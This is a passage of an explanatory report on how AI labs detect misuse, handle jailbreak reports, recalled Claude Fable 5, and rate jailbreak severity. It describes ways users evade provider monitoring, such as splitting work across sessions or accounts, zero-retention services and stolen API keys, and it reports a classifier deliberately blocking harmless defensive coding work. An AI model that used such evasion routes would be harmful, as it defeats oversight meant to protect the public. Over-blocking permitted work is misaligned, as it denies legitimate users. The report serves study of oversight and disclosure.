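### What the model provider can see

OpenAI and Google could not have told from the request alone whether an audit of PHP was meant to protect websites or attack them, because defenders and attackers both begin by asking a model to look for mistakes in the same public code. They differ in what they do with the answer, which the provider usually doesn't see.

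With a harness such as OpenClaw, much more happens out of view. The model only returns text, which may include a command. The harness runs any command on the user's computer and controls how much of the result goes back to the model with the next request.

| Event | What the model provider sees |
|---|---|
| The harness sends a task with some of the agent's notes | The text it sends, but not the rest of the files |
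| The model proposes a command | The command |
| The harness runs the command | Only the output that the harness sends back |
| A program that the model wrote runs again every night | Nothing, unless the program calls the model |
| The user switches to another company's model for one step | Nothing about that step, unless a later request includes it |
| The user runs an open-weight model at home | Nothing |

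The agent that phoned its owner illustrates the problem. The model provider could have seen code for registering a number and placing a call. The phone company could have seen a new customer, and the voice service a short conversation. Each of these is ordinary, and only the owner's computer held the complete record. If the owner had used different models for different steps, no model provider would have seen all the code.

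A provider still sees a good deal. An agent that works for hours has to keep sending the model a record of what has happened so far, so its requests can contain long extracts from files, emails and earlier commands. A company that also makes the harness, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, can design it to report more. But a user who wants to hide something can choose an outside harness and leave the revealing parts out of the requests, or move the sensitive steps to a model running on their own computer.

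## How labs detect new uses after release

A provider has to find a few important conversations among the millions it can see. It usually starts with automated checks on every message, then looks for patterns across many conversations, and finally has people investigate what looks suspicious. The later steps depend less on knowing in advance what to look for, but they cover much less of the traffic.

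Most public evidence about this work comes from the companies' own threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from propaganda to missile software. Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, so they help show how detection works but can't show how often it fails.

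### What live classifiers catch

A safety classifier screens for categories of harm that its makers have defined. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The classifier apparently blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute.

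The classifier had flagged a familiar danger, and the investigators who followed up found a business that no category described. Its platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

A use that falls outside the categories may not trigger an alert for the lab to follow up. Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the same classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but these projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

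Some harms are also impossible to see in a single exchange. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. They talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

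Attacks change even within a defined category. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. The researchers took some of the jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, which they relabeled by hand, and the rest from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts. For each day, they drew JailbreakChat prompts at random, weighted by net votes, to imitate the way a popular jailbreak spreads.

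A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week, without further human help, on new prompts labeled by the previous version. This reduced missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless prompts. It worked as well as retraining with human labels for all the earlier prompts.

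Retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so last week's detector could recognize most of this week's jailbreaks. If a completely new kind appears, the detector labels it harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, that tests what a prompt does. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request that came with it, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them.

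Active monitoring needs no training, and it caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed. It was less accurate on ordinary jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. It also relies on a list of questions already known to be harmful, so it can detect new ways to cause known harms but not new kinds of harm.

The weekly retraining would probably work less well on a real service, where jailbreaks must be far rarer than in the dataset, which had about one in every six prompts. Suppose the true share is one in 10,000. In a million prompts, the retrained detector would catch nearly all of the 100 jailbreaks but would also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts. About ten in eleven of the prompts it was next trained to treat as jailbreaks would then be harmless. A company could avoid this by having people check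 the 1,100 or so flagged prompts before retraining.

The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and used a single message. A detector would presumably go out of date faster against attackers who adapt to refusals.

### Finding patterns nobody has named

A company can find uses that nobody has defined by grouping similar conversations and looking at what the groups contain. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A Claude model summarizes each conversation in a sample, leaving out identifying details, and software groups summaries with similar meanings. The model then gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups under broader headings. Analysts can browse the results without reading individual conversations.

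Clio doesn't require anyone to choose the categories beforehand, unlike Anthropic's later study of Cowork. Anthropic said Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation looked like a violation. The dating personas might have stood out in the same way, since thousands of conversations followed nearly the same instructions.

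Clio protects privacy partly by hiding groups with too few people, which also hides rare uses. Suppose analysts see only groups of at least 100 people in a sample of a million conversations. A use making up one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in the sample and stay hidden, even though it would happen 1,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. New uses are usually rare at first, so this kind of system tends to reveal them only after they have spread.

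A company can also search by user instead of by subject. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful applications. This kind of search can turn up an unexpected subject, but only among people the company already has a reason to watch.

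Failed attempts can also help a provider detect a new use. One AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. An attacker searching by trial and error has to send many requests that don't work, so a provider can look for a burst of refusals without knowing which technique will eventually succeed.

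### Investigations, bans and tips

Investigators start with a suspicious account and look for others that share its payment details, network addresses or habits. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had both helped to find them. About two-thirds had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

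Investigators can recognize a kind of misuse before there is a good detector for it. In September 2026, Anthropic listed software for conventional weapons among the new categories of misuse it had identified since November 2025. One group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The existing safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has since launched classifiers designed to better detect weapons work.

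However, Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons development, so the company had anticipated the danger, and it says it found the group while investigating suspected weapons work. The investigators filled a gap between a written rule and the detectors that enforce it, which is easier than finding a danger nobody had imagined.

Information from outside the company also helps. Anthropic says it found five of the nine influence operations in its September report through its investigations, two through automated detection and two through outside tips. Some of the investigations may also have started with an automated alert. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, and led to an operation that was putting pro-Russian material on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic gave this operation the highest rating for reach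 of any it rated. Anthropic's own systems had missed the operation, or at least had not led to a ban.

The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed banned users returning to its service. Anthropic then found a Claude account writing batches of 50 political posts meant to look like spontaneous opinions from ordinary Kenyans. Sharing such information helps because a company that bans someone usually can't see where they go next.

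Bans often fail to keep people out for long. The operator of the virus-research platform returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. An Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts spread across 16 single-person organizations. A banned account is cheap to replace when access is free or costs $20, so a ban works best when the company also learns to recognize the person's behavior.

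Companies can pass that knowledge on by publishing threat reports, which describe a type of activity to look for and include details such as web addresses and account names. For example, several companies have described large-scale attempts to copy their models by training other models on their answers. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has raised the problem since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026. Attackers can also learn from these reports how they were detected, which may be why Anthropic shares some indicators only with partners.

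### New abilities or familiar ones at scale

The September cases mostly involved known abilities. The table lists the first signal in five of them and whatever Anthropic reported about how long they lasted.

| Operation | First signal | How long it ran | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform for virus researchers | Classifier block in May 2026 | Start unknown; returned within days of the ban | Scientific writing and programming |
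| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from investigators | Unknown, but with daily output | Scripts, posts and staff management |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Several sessions | Large numbers of short posts |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Anthropic's investigation | At least 11 weeks | Rewritten news in about 20 languages |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | Anthropic's investigation | From mid-May 2026 to August at the latest | Programming and testing |

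The 11-week figure for the fake news sites is inferred from the fact that the sites were publishing coordinated articles by September 11, 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onward. For most operations, Anthropic doesn't say when the misuse began or when it first noticed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the average time to detection, which affects how long a harmful use continues as much as the fix delay does.

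Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model. Stronger safeguards are probably part of the reason. For instance, a researcher planning risky work on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on the others blocked such work. The stronger models had also been available for less time and to fewer people, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

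Evidence from the victims of cyberattacks supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. They worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and kept going for little money. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

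Anthropic likewise concludes that none of the hacking operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique, though some used newly found flaws. A lone French-speaking activist exploited an undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress and got into at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group left agents examining network equipment, and in one month they found more than a dozen possible new flaws. These attackers were using AI to find new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. The NCSC's description of the autumn attacks doesn't rule out the same thing happening elsewhere.

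A company that monitors only for unfamiliar subjects would miss most of this change. It would also need to track how often familiar activities occur, how quickly an account carries them out and how many targets it has. A security professional may scan one client's network in a day, while one of the groups in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

The NCSC could see the rise because organizations reported incidents regardless of which model the attackers had used. According to Martin, the agency says current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Victims' reports can reveal misuse of a model that no provider monitors, but only after an attack has begun.

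### What companies have promised to look for

Few companies have committed in writing to finding risks they haven't already named. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on identifying previously unknown risks. Their policies concentrate on predefined dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't set out a process for detecting new ones.

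The overall scores were low too, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Even a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score only 54% overall and 47% on identifying risks.

These scores measure written promises, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's actual practice may differ. The part of the assessment about unknown risks focuses on open-ended red-teaming, so a company could score badly on it and still monitor its users closely. But a company that hasn't promised to look for new uses can stop looking without breaking its policy, and outsiders might not find out.

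### Where monitoring fails

Users can avoid later scrutiny most directly by choosing a service that doesn't keep conversations. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each message as it passes, but nobody can search or group the conversations afterward. The virus-research platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic still learned a good deal about the platform, apparently because its developers did some of their programming through other accounts. After the bans, the platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partners offering zero retention.

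Splitting up a task can hide its purpose even when the provider keeps every conversation. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions later on. A person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 accounts. The dating company split its work between providers, using Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies.

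Stolen and resold access makes it harder to tell who is using the model. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account, for a month and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A lab that treats each account as one person would mistake the activist for a legitimate business and the reseller's customers for a single heavy user.

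Some resellers also cheat their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent the requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers, and others would then misuse Claude through those accounts.

Providers can't monitor open-weight models on users' own computers, or finished software that no longer needs the provider's model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build the state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with a local AI model, so banning the consultant stopped the programming help but not the surveillance.

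### The privacy cost of seeing more

A provider could narrow most of these gaps by collecting more information about everyone.

| Gap | What would narrow it | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the provider doesn't keep | Storing them for a limited time | Confidential work sits on someone else's servers |
| Work split across accounts | Linking accounts by identity, payment or device | Less anonymity |
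| Work split across providers | Companies sharing records | One company's mistaken suspicion can follow a user to others |
| Actions on the user's computer | A harness that reports them | The provider learns about private files and programs |
| Open-weight models run at home | Nothing the original developer can do through monitoring | None |

These investigations also intrude on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Most of the 35 research efforts in Anthropic's 30-day search were ordinary science. In another investigation, Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, and the investigation exposed sensitive information in some of their messages.

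Anthropic argues that safe access to AI for advanced biology will require checking users and their institutions, and keeping enough data to see at least the basics of how they use it. Its cases support this for known dangers, but Anthropic is judging its own need for customers' data, and its report doesn't estimate how much misuse keeping more data would prevent.

A company that wants to discover unexpected uses has to keep some conversations that look harmless, either to group them or to replay them with an unreleased model. Keeping only the conversations that a classifier has flagged would help investigators with known kinds of misuse and leave most people's conversations unstored, but it would do little to find new uses, because nobody has built a classifier to flag them.

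A company could keep a broad sample of conversations for a short time, keep flagged ones longer, and let analysts see only groups of conversations unless they have a specific reason to investigate. This seems better than storing everything or storing only what a classifier flags. It would still miss rare uses. People would also have to trust the company to follow its own rules, so outside audits of who reads which conversations would be valuable.

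Closer monitoring is easiest to justify for the most capable new models. Once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous task, a careful attacker can switch to it and avoid the monitoring, while ordinary customers still lose privacy. A company could therefore keep more data in the first months after a release, when it knows least about the model and attackers have no equal substitute, and keep less as open models catch up.

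## How reported safeguard failures are rated and repaired

Developers can also learn about safeguard failures from people who report them, without reducing other users' privacy. But someone who gets past a safeguard often has little reason to tell the company. The test may have broken the terms of service, the company may not provide a way to report failures, and the person may get neither money nor a reply.

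### What makes people report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to punish people who do such testing in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* welcomes good-faith research, but it deals with the security of the company's systems and user data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say standard security programs often exclude jailbreaks, so people who report one can't be sure a safe harbor covers them.

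*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. Developers would offer a safe harbor to outside testers. In return, testers would avoid harming real users and systems, protect people's privacy, and give the developer a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it. They would also use a standard report form, so that recipients have the information they need to act.

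The tester also needs somewhere to send the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. A Gemini user can mark an answer as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe the method that produced it. Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

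In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain why companies don't respond, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason. Both also have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments.

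OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept the company's grade, which is based on an unpublished standard. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Secrecy protects the public until a jailbreak is fixed, but after that it mostly protects the company's reputation. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty program, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

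Unlike its older program, Anthropic's newer program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. Also unlike the older program, it doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company was more open here because of outside pressure after the government recalled the model, not because hacking is more dangerous than biological weapons.

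### What bounties and contests have found

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. Anthropic has tried several versions for jailbreaks.

| Program | Who could take part | Highest single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty announced in summer 2024 | Invited researchers | $15,000 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | The public | $20,000 |
| Bounty in spring 2025 | Invited researchers | $25,000 |
| Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks, from mid-2026 | Anyone | None |

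Both invitation-only bounties in the table gave testers access to safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic (2025) said it limited the second to invited researchers so that it could give timely feedback. In May 2025 the company also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums, so someone can help without jailbreaking a model themselves.

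The February 2025 challenge tested Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers that follow a written list of principles about what the model may discuss. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, ran the challenge from February 3 to 10 and reports the results in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about weapons, one per level. The first to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks would win $10,000, and the first to do it with one universal jailbreak would win $20,000.

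The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model, or almost 900 each. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore paid about 18 cents in prize money per chat, which was a cheap way to learn that the safeguard could fail across a whole class of questions. The results do not show how often an ordinary user would succeed, because participants knew what they had to extract and could learn from each refusal.

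Later tests suggest that testers' skill matters more than the number of attempts. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for a newer defense in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. If the attempts were independent, this result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 66,000 succeeds, and only for testers using similar methods. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a much stronger way of searching for jailbreaks. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

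The security company Gray Swan has run 19 public red-teaming contests and uses the attacks people invent there to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which counts 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, also measures how agents behave while working for users. In the November 2026 results, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would risk a ban long before the fiftieth. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against people who can easily try again.

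FAR.AI instead measures how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four models under identical conditions in July 2026. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If most of the $300 went to computing at list price, a heavily discounted subscription could reduce the total to tens of dollars or less. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had withstood this test.

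### When a flaw affects several companies

A jailbreak may work on models from several developers, but most reports go to only one. Under the current nondisclosure agreements, it's unclear whether a researcher who reports such a jailbreak to OpenAI is allowed to warn Anthropic too. The company that receives the report can repair its model while the others remain vulnerable.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that people often did not know what to report or where. Those who did had to fill in several different forms, and organizations that received reports rarely passed them on. The accompanying article, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), introduced a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets anyone fill in one report and send it to everyone who needs it.

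At its launch on July 1, 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. One is CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Its staff will review a report and, if they think it warrants disclosure, arrange that with the affected companies. They can also assign the flaw a public identification number and publish a notice, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Users of a hosted model don't have to install a fix, so a notice would mainly help companies that build products on the model and outsiders who want to know whether the flaw was fixed.

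Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to verify who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak, tell every affected company and government agency at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy for repairs. Afterwards the finder could publish and would receive a bounty paid by the companies. The organization would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. Outsiders currently have almost none of these figures.

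None of this requires companies to cooperate. Longpre told Stanford's news service that companies would have to change their policies and that the plan "can’t just be a framework on paper" (Myers, *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*).

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a report about one safeguard failure led to a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found that Fable 5 would do security work it was supposed to refuse if they presented the request differently. According to Anthropic, the model found several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

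On June 12 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

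The finders were an organized team at a company that works with Anthropic, not Pliny or another member of the public. Other accounts of what led to the order involve more people than Anthropic's does. CNAS mentions researchers at several other companies, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions another cybersecurity researcher.

Outsiders know the government's reasons mostly from such secondhand accounts. According to CyberScoop, officials reportedly concluded that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. CNAS says that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". At that point Anthropic described the problem as a possible narrow jailbreak and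 said it had received only verbal evidence of it.

The officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release freely. A gap in those safeguards could be a warning even if the first output it let through was harmless. A shutdown also removes the risk of misuse while the gap is being fixed. But export controls were a clumsy way to get a shutdown, since they formally applied only to foreigners and took Mythos 5 away from the people using it for defense.

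Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting AI models may sometimes be justified, but he objected to the lack of a transparent process with consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility toward Anthropic had played a part. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and pointed out that the order did not cover a comparable OpenAI product.

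### Why Fable 5 blocks harmless requests

Because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, Anthropic sorts requests about security work into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block "high-risk dual use", which includes work that professionals do with a client's permission, such as breaking into a network to test it. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. The fourth group is benign work, such as debugging and installing patches.

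A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets it to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and they include much of the low-risk group and some benign work. With a wider margin, the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but refuses more honest users. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. In the month before release, it also doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

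The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behavior, but is still much less serious than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic rated Amazon's finding as minor.

To support this, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model from 2025. The signers of the open letter also wrote that other models could reproduce the results. This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, since someone might have used it later on harder tasks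 that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it didn't say how many harder tasks it had tried.

### What the repair achieved

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who keeps trying may still get through, but Anthropic says the answers they get may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure also covers only that technique, and small changes in wording defeated OpenAI's 2023 safeguard.

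Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own comparison. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards refuse the request, someone who tries Amazon's technique may still get much the same help from this weaker model. The repair therefore helps most if the technique could also have given access to abilities that Opus 4.8 doesn't have.

Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and said it would keep refining it. The company gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair's benefits outweigh the additional false alarms.

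Moussouris had predicted this result before Anthropic made the repair. Anthropic had privately shown her the research and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told a reporter quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic was not paying her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs, she explains that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. So the research did not show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in software that people use.

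Her main objection is that the behavior was ordinary defensive work. Every day, people who protect software have to find flaws, fix them, and write tests to confirm that the fixes work. In her view, a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Attackers can also use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls don't cover, and she expected many of these to match Fable 5 within months.

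After Fable 5 returned, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argued that the new safeguards were slowing down defenders, as feared. Defenders whose requests set off the classifier get a weaker model, and most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5. The article also predicts that other US developers will adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out for controls of their own.

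Anthropic concedes much of this. It describes the behavior Amazon found as routine defensive work and admits that the repair catches more honest users. But Moussouris also calls models that limit themselves more dangerous than models without guardrails, and her evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Weaker models could already do the tasks in Amazon's report, so blocking those tasks mainly hurt defenders. That doesn't show what would happen if attackers could freely use abilities that only the strongest model has. Moussouris does accept that some guardrails should stay.

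### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about whether the jailbreak was serious, and Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which needs no urgent response, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each jailbreak gets four scores.

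| What the score measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth: how many tasks or targets it works on | One software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort turns it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
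| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get the level, and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding makes sense if each extra point also stands for several times more risk, because the scores then work like logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. Zero on such a scale means a small amount rather than none, so Anthropic needs a separate rule for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

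The total sets a minimum level. Staff can't lower it, but they can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, for example because no repair is likely soon or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

One of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Getting a model to reproduce a harmless example from common programming tutorials is rated CJS-0.

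### How the same finding can go from critical to zero

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw shortly before then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very high. A jailbreak that worked only on this flaw would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. But the rules list the discovery of a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Staff could therefore have rated the jailbreak CJS-4.

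If someone instead uses a jailbreak to get a current model to find Log4Shell, the rating is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing as in the previous case, but every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so an attacker learns nothing that wasn't freely available and the capability gain is zero.

Ratings can therefore go out of date. A jailbreak that deserves CJS-4 in the week after a release may deserve a much lower rating a year later, even if nobody has fixed it, because open-weight models have caught up. This is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix first, since blocking one model achieves little when an attacker can use another. But if every developer compares its model with its rivals', a dangerous ability stops counting towards the rating as soon as a few of them have failed to contain it, which creates an awkward incentive for the industry.

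The scale also supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline added little or no capability and would probably rate CJS-0 or CJS-1. Anthropic drafted the scale while it was making this argument, which is a reason for someone else to do the scoring. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how serious they are and decide on their own when to make repairs.

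CNAS proposed that government agencies rate jailbreaks instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, run it on other companies' models and then rate it. The CNAS criteria also differ somewhat from those in Anthropic's draft. CNAS would score depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent on a long task. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this, although a jailbreak that lasts through hours of agent work could be far more useful to an attacker than one that produces a single reply.

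Neither proposal includes a score for how many people can use the model, and Anthropic treats repair time only as a possible reason to raise a rating. Yet the number of users and the repair time both strongly affect how often people will find and misuse a flaw before it is fixed. Cheap access also makes one of Anthropic's four scores, ease of weaponization, less useful. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower, even though retries cost almost nothing on a flat-fee plan.

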